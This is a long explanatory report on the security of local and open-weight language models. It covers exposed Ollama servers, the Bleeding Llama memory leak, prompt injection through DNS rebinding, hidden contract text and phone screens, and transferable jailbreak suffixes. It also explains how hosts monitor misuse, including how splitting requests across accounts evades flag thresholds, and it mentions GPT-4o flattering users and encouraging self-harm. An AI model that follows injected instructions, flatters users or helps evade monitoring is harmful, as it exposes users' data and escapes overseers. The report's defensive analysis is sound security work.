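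Some thieves resell access to these servers. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced some of this traffic to a business. Bots searched the internet for exposed AI servers. Within two to eight hours on average, other machines tested whether each server worked and how good its answers were. A website then sold access to models from more than thirty providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price.

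Most visitors to an open server only check what it offers. In late October 2026 the fraud-detection company Vectoral put fourteen decoys online, which received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the requests only took inventory, for example by listing the installed models. Only about 6% of addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. Many of these sent a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with different numbers each time so that a canned reply would fail. A reseller would have good reason to check models this way, since anyone can give a small model the name of an expensive one. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers listing models under names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus", which were probably renamed small models.

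Rapid7's scan provides some evidence of what happens to real owners' servers, which decoys can't show. Of the 7,675 open servers it found, 4,209 (54.8%) had signs of outside access in their lists of models. The most common sign, on 3,091 servers, was an entry with a name like "zzvitals-beacon", which somebody had apparently created as a marker. On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded a model from a bare internet address, so whoever runs that address knows that the server accepts commands and can make outside connections. These traces suggest that strangers changed the servers, but not that they stole anything.

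An attack can cost the owner more when the local server passes requests to a paid service. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open servers had at least one model that runs on Ollama's cloud computers. If the owner is signed in, a stranger might be able to use the owner's account. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it doesn't know how often this would have worked.

Thieves also use other people's models to plan break-ins. In the summer of 2026, attackers sent one of Symantec's decoys the complete instructions for an AI agent to find targets, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, notes that working through a stranger's server keeps attackers anonymous and out of reach of a provider's account bans. The tool that Sysdig captured in June was less clearly criminal. It ran for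 about eight and a half hours in its first session, but it attacked only private practice machines, and Sysdig couldn't tell what its maker intended.

### Leaked memory and secrets

Marr observes that Ollama doesn't store conversations directly, which limits what a visitor can read through its normal functions. But the server must hold a conversation in memory while processing it, often along with passwords and keys for other services. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw it named Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482), which let strangers copy some of that memory.

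The flaw was in how Ollama read GGUF files, which state the size of each block of weights. An attacker could, for example, upload a file that gave a block's size as a million numbers when it contained only a thousand. Ollama did not check for the mismatch, so it read past the end of the block into adjacent memory and saved what it found there as part of a new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's ordinary function for sharing models to send the new model to their own server. The attack took three requests, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* confirms that neither creating the model nor sending it required a login.

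Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) lists users' prompts, system prompts and API keys among the data at risk. For the contract company, that could include clauses from the agreements the lawyers were discussing, and perhaps the key to the document store. Cyera rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10 and estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, but didn't explain how it got that figure. Its advisory doesn't name any victims. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Ollama shipped the fix in version 0.17.1 on 25 February, about ten weeks before the disclosure. The new version checks the stated size against the actual data.

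Many owners are slow to install fixes. An older flaw called Probllama (CVE-2024-37032) let attackers place files on a server and then take control of it. Ollama fixed it in version 0.1.34, but LeakIX estimates that about 1,000 of the 12,269 exposed Ollama servers it counted still run vulnerable versions. Rapid7 found 55 servers with model names that contained disguised paths to password files and other secrets, a method that resembles the Probllama technique. Somebody was trying to read those files, but it isn't clear from the names whether they succeeded.

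LeakIX argues that a password wouldn't have prevented either flaw, but would have kept strangers from reaching it. Because the servers have no login, anyone on the internet can try to exploit the next flaw as soon as they learn of it.

### Prompt injection

An attacker who can write to a server can also change the instructions its model follows. In August 2026, Oasis Security, a security company, disclosed a way to do this through NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, when it used Ollama on a Windows machine. The victim only had to open a malicious web page, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). The attack used DNS rebinding. The attacker's site loads normally, and then the attacker points its domain name at the victim's own computer. Because the name has not changed, the browser lets the page communicate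 with the local server.

Ollama normally checks which site a request comes from, but that check fails once the server accepts connections beyond 127.0.0.1. A malicious web page could then rewrite the model's chat template and add hidden instructions to every later conversation. Cross (2026) notes in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* that the change was not visible to the agent software. A malicious download could contain the same kind of altered template, but in this attack the operator starts with a clean file.

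Prompt injection can also work when nobody has altered the server. Suppose a supplier puts a sentence in white text on page 40 of a contract, telling any AI system that reads it to email the other suppliers' prices to a certain address. When a lawyer asks about renewal dates, the search software finds page 40 and adds it to the model's input. The model receives the lawyer's question and the supplier's sentence as one string of tokens. Training may help it distinguish them, but the software doesn't stop it from following instructions in the contract. If the model has an email tool and follows the sentence, it will output a request to send the email, and the application may send it. A login doesn't prevent this attack, because the lawyer is a legitimate user. SentinelLABS warns that images can carry such instructions too, and found that 22% of the hosts it studied ran models that could process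 images.

The consequences of an attack depend on the tools the model can use. Over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS survey advertised tool calling, which the group considers the most serious risk it found. That figure probably overstates the danger, because a scan of Ollama can show that a model can produce tool requests, but not whether any application carries them out or what that application is allowed to do. Rapid7 found models for document search on 28% of open servers and suspects that many serve internal files, but it didn't inspect their contents.

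Servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, carry a more direct risk. An open MCP server may give a stranger access to files or databases without having to trick a model. By late January 2026, searches for these servers made up 60% of the attack traffic that Pillar Security recorded. Intruder also found 92 open installations of Flowise, a program for building AI agents. In the one that Marr describes, Flowise hid the stored passwords, but a visitor might still have been able to use the connected tools, which had access to those passwords.

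### One flaw on many servers

Exposed servers have thousands of owners, but many run similar models in the same format. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every count it used. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts. SentinelLABS warns that a single flaw in how such models process certain text could affect a large part of the exposed servers at once.

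SentinelLABS doesn't identify such a flaw. Two different models stored in the same format, Q4_K_M, will respond differently to the same prompt, but the same code reads both files, so a bug in that code could affect both. Bleeding Llama, for example, was a bug in shared software that affected every unpatched version, whatever model the owner had chosen. A prompt that defeats one model's refusals is also likely to work on other unmodified copies of that model.

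Hosted services concentrate even more users on a few models, but their operators can fix a flaw for everyone at once and know whom to contact. SentinelLABS couldn't determine the type of network for between 16% and 19% of the hosts it studied, and even where it could, there may be nobody with the authority to disconnect a machine in someone's home.

### How easily models give way

Attackers who reach a model may still have to get past its refusals. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) reports Cisco's test of eight open-weight models. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts designed to make it break its rules. They also held longer conversations that began innocently and gradually became more harmful, or that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces.

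Attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average with a single prompt and 64% of the time with a conversation. The rate rose from 22% to 93% for Mistral Large 2 and from 13% to 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was more resistant, at 6% and 40%. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the lowest rate in conversations, 26%. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on safety, but the model is also very small and may have been less able to produce what the attacker wanted. Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems, used a language model to judge success and acknowledges that some of the model's verdicts may be wrong.

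These figures now describe an earlier generation of models. Evidence from 2026 suggests that many attackers don't use long conversations. Only about 33 of the 11,312 addresses that reached Vectoral's decoys sent prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. The tool that Sysdig captured simply described its work to the model as an authorised security test, and its first requests specified a version of Llama with the refusals already removed. For prompt injection, the more relevant measure is how often a model follows instructions that didn't come from its user, but Cisco's overall scores don't separate this from other kinds of misuse.

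The test shows how much depends on each model's training when there is no host to provide safeguards, such as filters that follow a whole conversation and limits on request rates. Mistral acknowledged that Large 2 had no moderation mechanisms, and Meta expected developers to adapt safety to their own uses. Refusals matter much less for the other harms. Even if a model rejected every dangerous request, strangers could still use it for harmless tasks at the owner's expense, and its refusals would not prevent a memory leak.

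### Are these ordinary misconfigurations?

Arguably, none of this is specific to AI, since engineers have left databases open to the internet for years. In January 2017, according to LeakIX, attackers wiped over 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. The Redis database had a similar problem until 2016, when its developers made it refuse outside connections unless the owner had configured them. Clark likewise advises companies to treat an open model server as they would an open database.

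Most of the attacks that scanners and decoys have recorded involve familiar problems with known remedies, such as open ports, missing passwords, old software and stolen computing time. Bleeding Llama was an ordinary programming error in the code that reads files, and a database could have had the same error. A stolen model is somewhat different from what thieves usually take from servers, because it can help them plan the next attack, but a password protects it just as well.

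Prompt injection is different because it uses the model's ability to follow instructions in text. Databases had a related problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command where the program expected something like a customer's name. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no comparable separation. Even the tool that Sysdig captured had this problem. Its prompts told the model to treat text from the target as data and never as instructions, which helps only as far as the model complies.

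### Defences

| Defence | Flaw it answers | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Accept connections only at 127.0.0.1, in Docker as well | Strangers can reach the server | Attacks from programs on the same machine |
| Put a private network or a proxy with a login in front | Remote users need access, but the server has no password | Stolen logins; misuse by employees |
| Install updates promptly | Known bugs such as Bleeding Llama and Probllama | Bugs that nobody has reported yet |
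| Allow outgoing connections only to a few approved addresses | Attackers can send data out or load models from their own servers | Leaks through an approved address |
| Switch off Ollama's cloud models | Strangers may spend money from the owner's account | Theft of local computing time |
| Limit what the model's tools can do, and have a person approve risky actions | The model may follow instructions hidden in a document | False answers |

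Several of these steps are easy to get wrong. The sample proxy configuration in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so the engineer has to add the login. With vLLM, the proxy also has to protect the functions that the server's own key doesn't cover. Cornelißen recommends testing from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection, because a server can look private from inside the office. If the list of models contains one that nobody in the company installed, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised, which means rebuilding it and replacing any passwords or keys it held, not just deleting the model. A clean list doesn't prove that nobody got in, since an intruder can delete entries, and LeakIX notes that Ollama doesn't log requests by default.

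Restricting a model's tools limits the damage from prompt injection much as it does with a backdoor. If the lawyers want the contract assistant to draft messages, the application can show a lawyer each message and its recipient before sending it, which gives the lawyer a chance to notice an unfamiliar address.

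## What changes when the model runs on a device an attacker can hold?

A company that runs a model on its own server can lock the server room and choose who connects. It loses that control when the model runs on somebody's phone, and the person holding the phone may be an attacker, who can copy the model, test attacks on it in private and ignore updates. Honest owners face a different risk. AI agents on phones can read messages and press buttons, so an agent could follow harmful instructions in a message from a stranger.

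### What runs on devices in 2026

A quantised language model can be small enough for a phone. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes up

3,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.5 gigabytes.

The phone also needs memory for the conversation, the operating system and other apps. Apple (2025) stored a phone model of about this size at 2 bits per weight, which halves the memory its weights need to 0.75 gigabytes. In June 2026 Apple announced a successor with 3 billion weights and a larger model with 20 billion. At 4 bits per weight, the larger one would take 10 gigabytes, too much for most phones' working memory. The device therefore keeps it in flash storage, alongside photos and apps, and uses only 1 to 4 billion of its weights at a time.

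Google's Gemini Nano is available on over 140 million devices, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Its next version builds on two small models from Gemma 4, whose weights Google publishes. Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives their file sizes as 4.2 and 5.9 gigabytes and recommends a phone with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. However, The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* reports that they can run with 6 and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a recent Pixel phone, the faster preview version produced about 19 tokens a second and the more accurate one about 5, roughly the pace of a slow reader. On laptops, Chrome downloads a Gemini Nano file of about 4 gigabytes.

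Most models on a phone are far smaller and do a single job. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports 320 model files on a virtual iPhone, including ones that sort text messages and predict when the battery will finish charging. Companies also put models on smart cameras, drones and autonomous vehicles, often using small graphics processors such as NVIDIA's Jetson boards.

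### Copying a closed model

A phone must be able to read a model's weights to run it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. Of these, 41% left the model unencrypted, so anyone could copy it from the app's installation file. The others encrypted it, but an app has to decrypt the weights before using them. The researchers ran such apps on a phone they controlled, copied the decrypted models from memory, and reported success with 66% of the protected apps. The 18 different models they recovered appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models, so the 66% probably covers only the apps they managed to test.

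Later tools automated the work. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) notes that the makers of one 2024 tool, DeMistify, tried it on 1,511 apps, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that DeMistify got 82.73% of the models running. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 model files they collected from Apple's systems. But *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on phone models by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, points out that custom encryption and unusual software can prevent an attacker from recovering a complete, usable model.

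An attacker who can't read a device's memory may still learn about the weights by measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it processes. The attacker feeds in known inputs, calculates the measurements that each guess at a weight would produce, and keeps the guess that fits best. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that took about 15 million measurements over ten days on a Jetson board. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the specialised circuits that newer graphics chips use for AI, and recovered weights from a two-layer network. They also detected emissions from a graphics chip 100 centimetres away through glass, although their work on language models at a distance was exploratory.

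These methods are far from able to copy a phone's language model. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. The attacker built a working approximation of a simple eight-layer network from 5,000 measurements, but 200,000 weren't enough for a 21-layer image model. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million. An attacker might need to recover much less if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because fine-tuning sometimes changes only a small subset of the weights. For now, it is much more practical for an attacker who controls the phone to copy the model from its memory.

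The theft can deprive a developer of its investment and its advantage over competitors. It adds less to general misuse, since anyone who wants a capable phone-sized model can download Gemma 4 legally. The greater security concern is that attackers can use the copy to defeat products that rely on that model.

### Practising attacks offline

The operator of a hosted service can notice someone sending thousands of slightly different inputs and block the account. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the same tests without the operator seeing or limiting them. The weights also let the attacker calculate how each small change to the input affects the output, which is much faster than guessing.

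Agyemang and colleagues tested Apple's text-message filters this way. The filters separate promotional messages from transactional ones such as delivery notices. The filter for Indian English classified all 20 test messages correctly, but it changed its answer on 13 of them when the researchers inserted characters that take up no space on the screen. The iPhone and iPad copies gave identical results because the files were the same. A scammer may not need such a trick, since the filters labelled eight or nine of ten unaltered handwritten phishing messages as transactional. The samples are small, and the researchers measured the models' labels, not whether the messages reached an inbox.

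Anyone can send a text message to a phone whose model reads them, but getting a manipulated input to other kinds of model may be harder. Huang and colleagues consider many attacks on models in phones impractical because the owner usually decides what the camera or microphone captures. That protection is weaker for a car, whose cameras have to read signs that strangers can alter.

An attacker may not need a copy of the target model. Huang and colleagues describe one study that attacked 38 of 53 Android apps by using public models similar to the ones inside them. In 2023, Zou and colleagues similarly used the weights of open chatbot models to compute suffixes, strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer requests they would normally refuse. The same suffixes also worked on some closed models, whose weights the researchers did not have.

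*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts one explanation from earlier research on images. Separately trained models tend to learn similar fragile cues, so a change that disrupts a cue in one model can disrupt it in another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) used a different search method and again reported high success transferring suffixes from Llama 2 and Vicuna to other models, including GPT-3.5, though all of these models are now old.

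*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input, which can transfer to other models, from attacks on its internal representations, which do not. It also argues that transfer matters most for universal jailbreaks, single strings that work with any forbidden request, because attackers at the time could not build one for a large closed model just by querying it.

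Defenders might be able to use transfer too. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether running a prompt on a small model first could reveal a jailbreak before the prompt reaches the large model. In one example, a prompt built for a 70-billion-weight Llama model also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m. This is weak evidence of transfer, because OPT-125m had no safety training to overcome.

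These studies don't establish how often suffixes work on the leading closed models of 2026. Attackers already have many open models to practise on, so stealing one from a phone helps only if it resembles the target more closely than those do. That might be true of some models, such as Apple's new ones, which are distilled from Google's Gemini (trained to imitate it), according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. None of these studies tested whether attacks transfer between Apple's models and Gemini.

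### Why repairs arrive slowly

A fix for an on-device model may have to pass through several companies before it reaches the device's owner. App developers often license a model from a specialist, which is why Sun and colleagues found the same 18 models in 347 apps. If one of those models had a flaw, the specialist would have to send a corrected version to each app's developer, each developer would have to test it and release an update, and each owner would have to install it. If a developer has abandoned the app, its users keep the flawed model. Testing also takes time because a quantised phone version can behave differently from the original.

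Apple controls more of this chain. According to Agyemang and colleagues, some of its models change only with the operating system, while the phone downloads others separately. Old phones eventually stop receiving new systems, and newer models may not fit them. The 20-billion-weight model requires Apple's most capable chips. The researchers found five models still shipping in iOS 12.5.8, a system for iPhones more than a decade old. But age alone doesn't make a model unsafe. Of the six text-filter files they took from an iPhone X running iOS 16, four were identical to files in iOS 26.1.

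Automatic downloads can help fix faulty models faster, but some device owners object to them. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes how a reporter deleted Chrome's model file and saw it return several minutes later. Google now offers a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads and updates. None of these studies measured how long faulty models remain in use.

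### Agents that can use the phone

The model in a phone agent receives the current screen, either as a screenshot or as the structured description that Android provides for screen readers. It outputs an action, such as a tap or text to type. Software on the phone carries out the action and sends back the next screen.

Android normally keeps apps apart, so a game can't read the owner's messages without permission. But if the owner gives an AI agent accessibility access, which Android designed for people with disabilities, the agent can read and operate other apps. Suppose the owner asks the agent to choose a restaurant and text the address to a friend. A stranger's review of the restaurant might contain an instruction for AI assistants to forward the owner's latest message to another number first. If the agent follows that instruction, Android's permission checks won't stop it, because the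 owner has already authorised it to open Messages and press Send.

*Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) notes that web attacks, such as adding pop-ups or invisible elements to a page, are hard to reuse on Android because the attacker would usually have to be the developer of the app on the screen, and a malicious app might not pass the store's review. Later papers study attacks that don't need a malicious app. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses content that ordinary users can post. It automatically finds the parts of a screenshot that a stranger could fill and writes text to suit the agent's task. *Not an A11y* (2026) examines instructions that reach the agent through Android's accessibility description, which can include text that doesn't appear on the screen.

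According to *MobileProbe* (2026), current phone agents have no reliable built-in way to tell genuine screen content from text an attacker has planted. Its testers had full control of a simulated phone and could put attack text on the screen themselves. The tests therefore measure how agents respond to such text, but not how easily a real attacker could get it onto someone's screen.

An agent faces this risk whether its model runs on the phone, as Gemma 4 can, or on a server, where Apple sends its most demanding agent tasks. Huang and colleagues recommend limited permissions and human approval, as for the contract assistant, and also recommend making sensitive actions reversible.

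### Protecting the weights

Encrypting the model file stops casual copying, but the weights still have to be readable while the model runs. A secure enclave addresses this by setting aside part of the processor and memory that the phone's ordinary operating system can't read. Many phones already have one, Arm's TrustZone, but it was designed for small programs. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) found that loading an 8-gigabyte model into TrustZone added 11.6 seconds before the first word of a reply. Without the phone's AI chip, processing a 512-token prompt took another 164 seconds. The paper's system cuts these delays by loading weights while it computes and by letting the enclave use the AI chip.

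Other designs leave most of the computation to an ordinary graphics chip but disguise the weights first. If *W* is a table of weights and *X* is the data, the chip multiplies *X* by a disguised version of *W*, and the enclave corrects the result to obtain *XW*. Adding a table of random numbers, *R*, would hide *W* well, but the enclave would then have to calculate *XR* to correct the result, which takes as much work as calculating *XW* itself.

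Designers therefore use disguises that need less computation, such as shuffling the columns of the table and multiplying each by a secret number. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that several leading schemes preserve patterns in the columns. For example, if a column contains 2 and 4, multiplying it by 3 gives 6 and 12, and the second number is still twice the first. When the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker can use such patterns to match the disguised columns to the public ones. The researchers extracted close copies this way. They also proposed a stronger disguise, but tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to the new scheme.

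Wang and colleagues measured the cost of TZ-LLM, and the other figures below come from Huang and colleagues' review.

| Protection | Measured cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the model in software (ModelObfuscator, DynaMO) | About 20% to 28% more memory | The running app still has to produce correct answers; DynaMO cut weight extraction only from 98.76% to 52.52% |
| Tie the model to one app (MMGuard) | 449 milliseconds longer to start, on average | The owner can alter the software that makes the check |
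| Run the whole model in an enclave (TZ-LLM) | First word 5.2% to 28.3% later; the rest 1.3% to 4.9% slower | Physical attacks on memory; outside measurements |
| Disguise weights for an ordinary chip (ArrowCloak) | 46% overhead compared with the same design undisguised | Zhou and colleagues' attack |
| Add a hidden mark that identifies stolen copies (THEMIS) | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy when training labels are missing | Works only after a theft, and converting the model can damage the mark |

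The enclave is the strongest of these defenses against an owner who controls the phone's software. It is weaker against someone with laboratory equipment, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt the contents of the memory chips.

Developers also need to stop attackers from changing the weights. Apple keeps many of its models in a part of storage that the phone checks when it starts. Agyemang and colleagues found no further check when an app loads a model. On their virtual iPhone, changing 16 bytes altered a suggestion model's answer on seven of eight test inputs. They had to jailbreak the device first, so an ordinary malicious app couldn't have done this. Restarting the device restored the original behaviour.

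### Keeping data on the device

Despite these attacks, local models still have the security advantage of keeping text off the internet and out of a provider's records, as the contract company's own server does. Phones also spread the data out, so an attacker who breaks into one phone gets one person's messages, whereas a breach of a central store could expose millions of people. Local models can also protect their owners. Chrome, for example, uses Gemini Nano to detect scams without sending the data to Google, though the same ability lets a phone scan private content. The privacy benefit depends on the app, which can run a model locally and still upload the conversation.

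Apple sends requests that are too difficult for a phone to its Private Cloud Compute servers, which it designed to process a request without keeping the data or letting administrators read it. The phone checks a server through attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a record of the software it is running. If Apple hasn't approved that software, the phone won't send the request. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

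Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the system to Google's data centres in June 2026. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. The phone's owner needs a connection and has to trust the chip makers' hardware as well as Apple, which decides what software the phone will accept. But the largest models' weights never reach a device that an attacker can hold.

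## What does a developer stop seeing once weights are public?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can see how people use it, but it can't see what they do when they run the weights elsewhere. How much protection is lost depends on how well monitoring of hosted models works. Anthropic and OpenAI have published many cases from their own monitoring, although both companies sell hosted models and choose which cases to publish.

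### From prompts to bans

When an employee uses a hosted assistant to draft letters in suppliers' names and redirect payments owed to them, the host receives the prompts, any uploaded files and the model's replies. It also knows which user account sent each request, how the account's owner paid, and the request's internet address and time. The host can therefore see when forty letters in forty suppliers' names all give the same new bank account number, even if each letter looks ordinary on its own.

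Small details can help show who is behind an account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of users who drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, though Hong Kong typically uses Traditional, and mostly worked during mainland Chinese office hours. OpenAI inferred that they were probably on the mainland.

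People can't read every conversation, so software screens them first. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden requests, scores each one. If the score is high enough, the service blocks the request or marks the account for review. Investigators then look for other accounts that share an internet address, a payment method or a distinctive block of text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company's investigators traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one account belonging to a French advertising agency. Finally, investigators decide whether to ban the accounts and whom to tell.

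Some investigations start with an outside tip. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing propaganda for a local radio station. Anthropic removed the account and built automatic detectors for similar behaviour. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of various kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

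### The 832 accounts

The most detailed public record of this work concerns hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 broad tactics, from reconnaissance to damaging the victim's systems.

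They recorded 13,873 actions across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Accounts averaged 16.7 actions each, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an "action" probably means one technique seen in one account, however many requests it took. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network.

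Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. The researchers acknowledge that some of that rise may reflect better detection. But requests also shifted towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered. Searches for valid user accounts there rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

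A victim could hardly have collected this information, because a company that finds malware on its network usually can't tell whether a model helped write it or what else the attacker asked for. The order of the requests also matters when judging risk. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, but received the maximum risk score of 100. It had built software that let Claude carry out much of an espionage campaign by itself, choosing each step based on the results of the last.

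The 832 accounts in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) are not a representative sample of criminals who use AI. They are only some of the accounts banned during the year studied, chosen because the company had enough detail to analyse them. People who avoided detection, who may be more careful or more skilled, are missing. The study is therefore better evidence of what attackers try to do with a hosted model than of how many do it.

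### How likely is detection?

Let *p* be the chance that a host flags any one harmful request. If the flags are independent, the chance of missing all of *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1% and an attacker sends 300 requests, this probability is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A classifier that misses 99% of harmful requests can therefore still catch a persistent attacker.

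However, a host can't ban everyone who is flagged once, because classifiers also flag innocent people. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless requests. If a million honest customers each send 300 requests, about 30,000 of them will be flagged at least once. The host might therefore investigate an account only after three flags, which gives attackers a reason to spread their work out.

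| How the attacker sends 300 requests | Chance of at least one flag | Chance that any account gets three flags |
|---|---|---|
| One account, *p* = 1% | 95% | 58% |
| Thirty accounts with ten requests each, *p* = 1% | 95% | 0.3% |
| One account, work presented as legitimate, *p* = 0.1% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Unmonitored local model, *p* = 0 | 0% | 0% |

Splitting requests across thirty accounts doesn't reduce the chance that the host flags something, but it makes each account look almost clean. If the host links the accounts, it can add up their flags, and the chance of detecting the attacker returns to 58%. For a local model that nobody monitors, that chance is zero however many requests the attacker sends.

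The numbers in the table are illustrative, and real flags aren't independent. A classifier that misses one well-disguised request will probably miss similar ones, so the formula tends to overstate a host's chances of catching a careful attacker. Anthropic found an extreme case in a network of more than 20 dating apps, where Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks while posing as thousands of people. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that the users thought they were talking to humans. Most of the accounts belonged to known reseller networks, and Anthropic says it often stops such accounts through general account-abuse checks, which don't depend on reading the conversations.

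Attackers also replace the accounts they lose. Anthropic attributed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba, which was collecting Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts so that it can act against all of them together.

### What disappears along with the prompts

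A host can learn of a new kind of misuse while people are still developing it. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). By September 2026, it had found the same methods among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A social network usually discovers a propaganda campaign after the posts appear, but the model's host may see someone planning it. The developer of a downloaded model would have to wait for a victim or an outside researcher to report the misuse.

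Attribution also becomes harder. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports. OpenAI concluded from these requests and other signs that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The social media posts they produced would have revealed much less about their employer.

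Once a model's weights are public, victims of its misuse may lose a warning from the developer. In 2026, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic could see this because the criminals were using Claude, and the company worked with authorities, industry partners and victims to limit the damage. If the criminals had used a model on their own machine, those customers would have had to rely on the provider's security team or wait for a ransom demand.

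Public weights make it harder for a developer to get fixes to users and to develop them in the first place. In April 2025, outside tests found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this for its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Developing a fix also requires examples of what went wrong. Anthropic used the 832 accounts to improve its classifiers, but the developer of an open model has no comparable collection unless users send one in.

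Governments lose evidence as well. Verizon used part of Anthropic's data in its 2026 report on data breaches. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody can run such a search across the private copies of an open model. A government deciding whether to restrict open releases will therefore find more documented misuse of hosted models than of local ones, even if local misuse is more common. The missing evidence also makes it hard to prove that open models cause much harm.

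### Looking for local use from outside

Researchers can recover some of the missing information from other sources. Download counts show how much interest a model attracts, and internet scans find thousands of exposed servers, but neither reveals much about what people do with the models. Scans would also miss a careful attacker's server, which would sit behind a firewall.

Figures from routing services such as OpenRouter leave out local use too, and their labels may name the wrong model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while presenting the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek did the same with some requests from programming tools. A count based on labels would have attributed these requests to open-weight models, although Claude answered them.

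Family trees of models are more useful for tracking how a release spreads. Fine-tuning leaves much of a model's original structure in place, so researchers can compare two sets of weights and estimate whether one descends from the other. This could help a repository find the descendants of a dangerous model even when uploaders hide where they came from. But Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work less well on models merged from several parents or trained only to imitate another model's answers. Most importantly, they require access to the weights, so the tree can't include a private copy on an attacker's computer.

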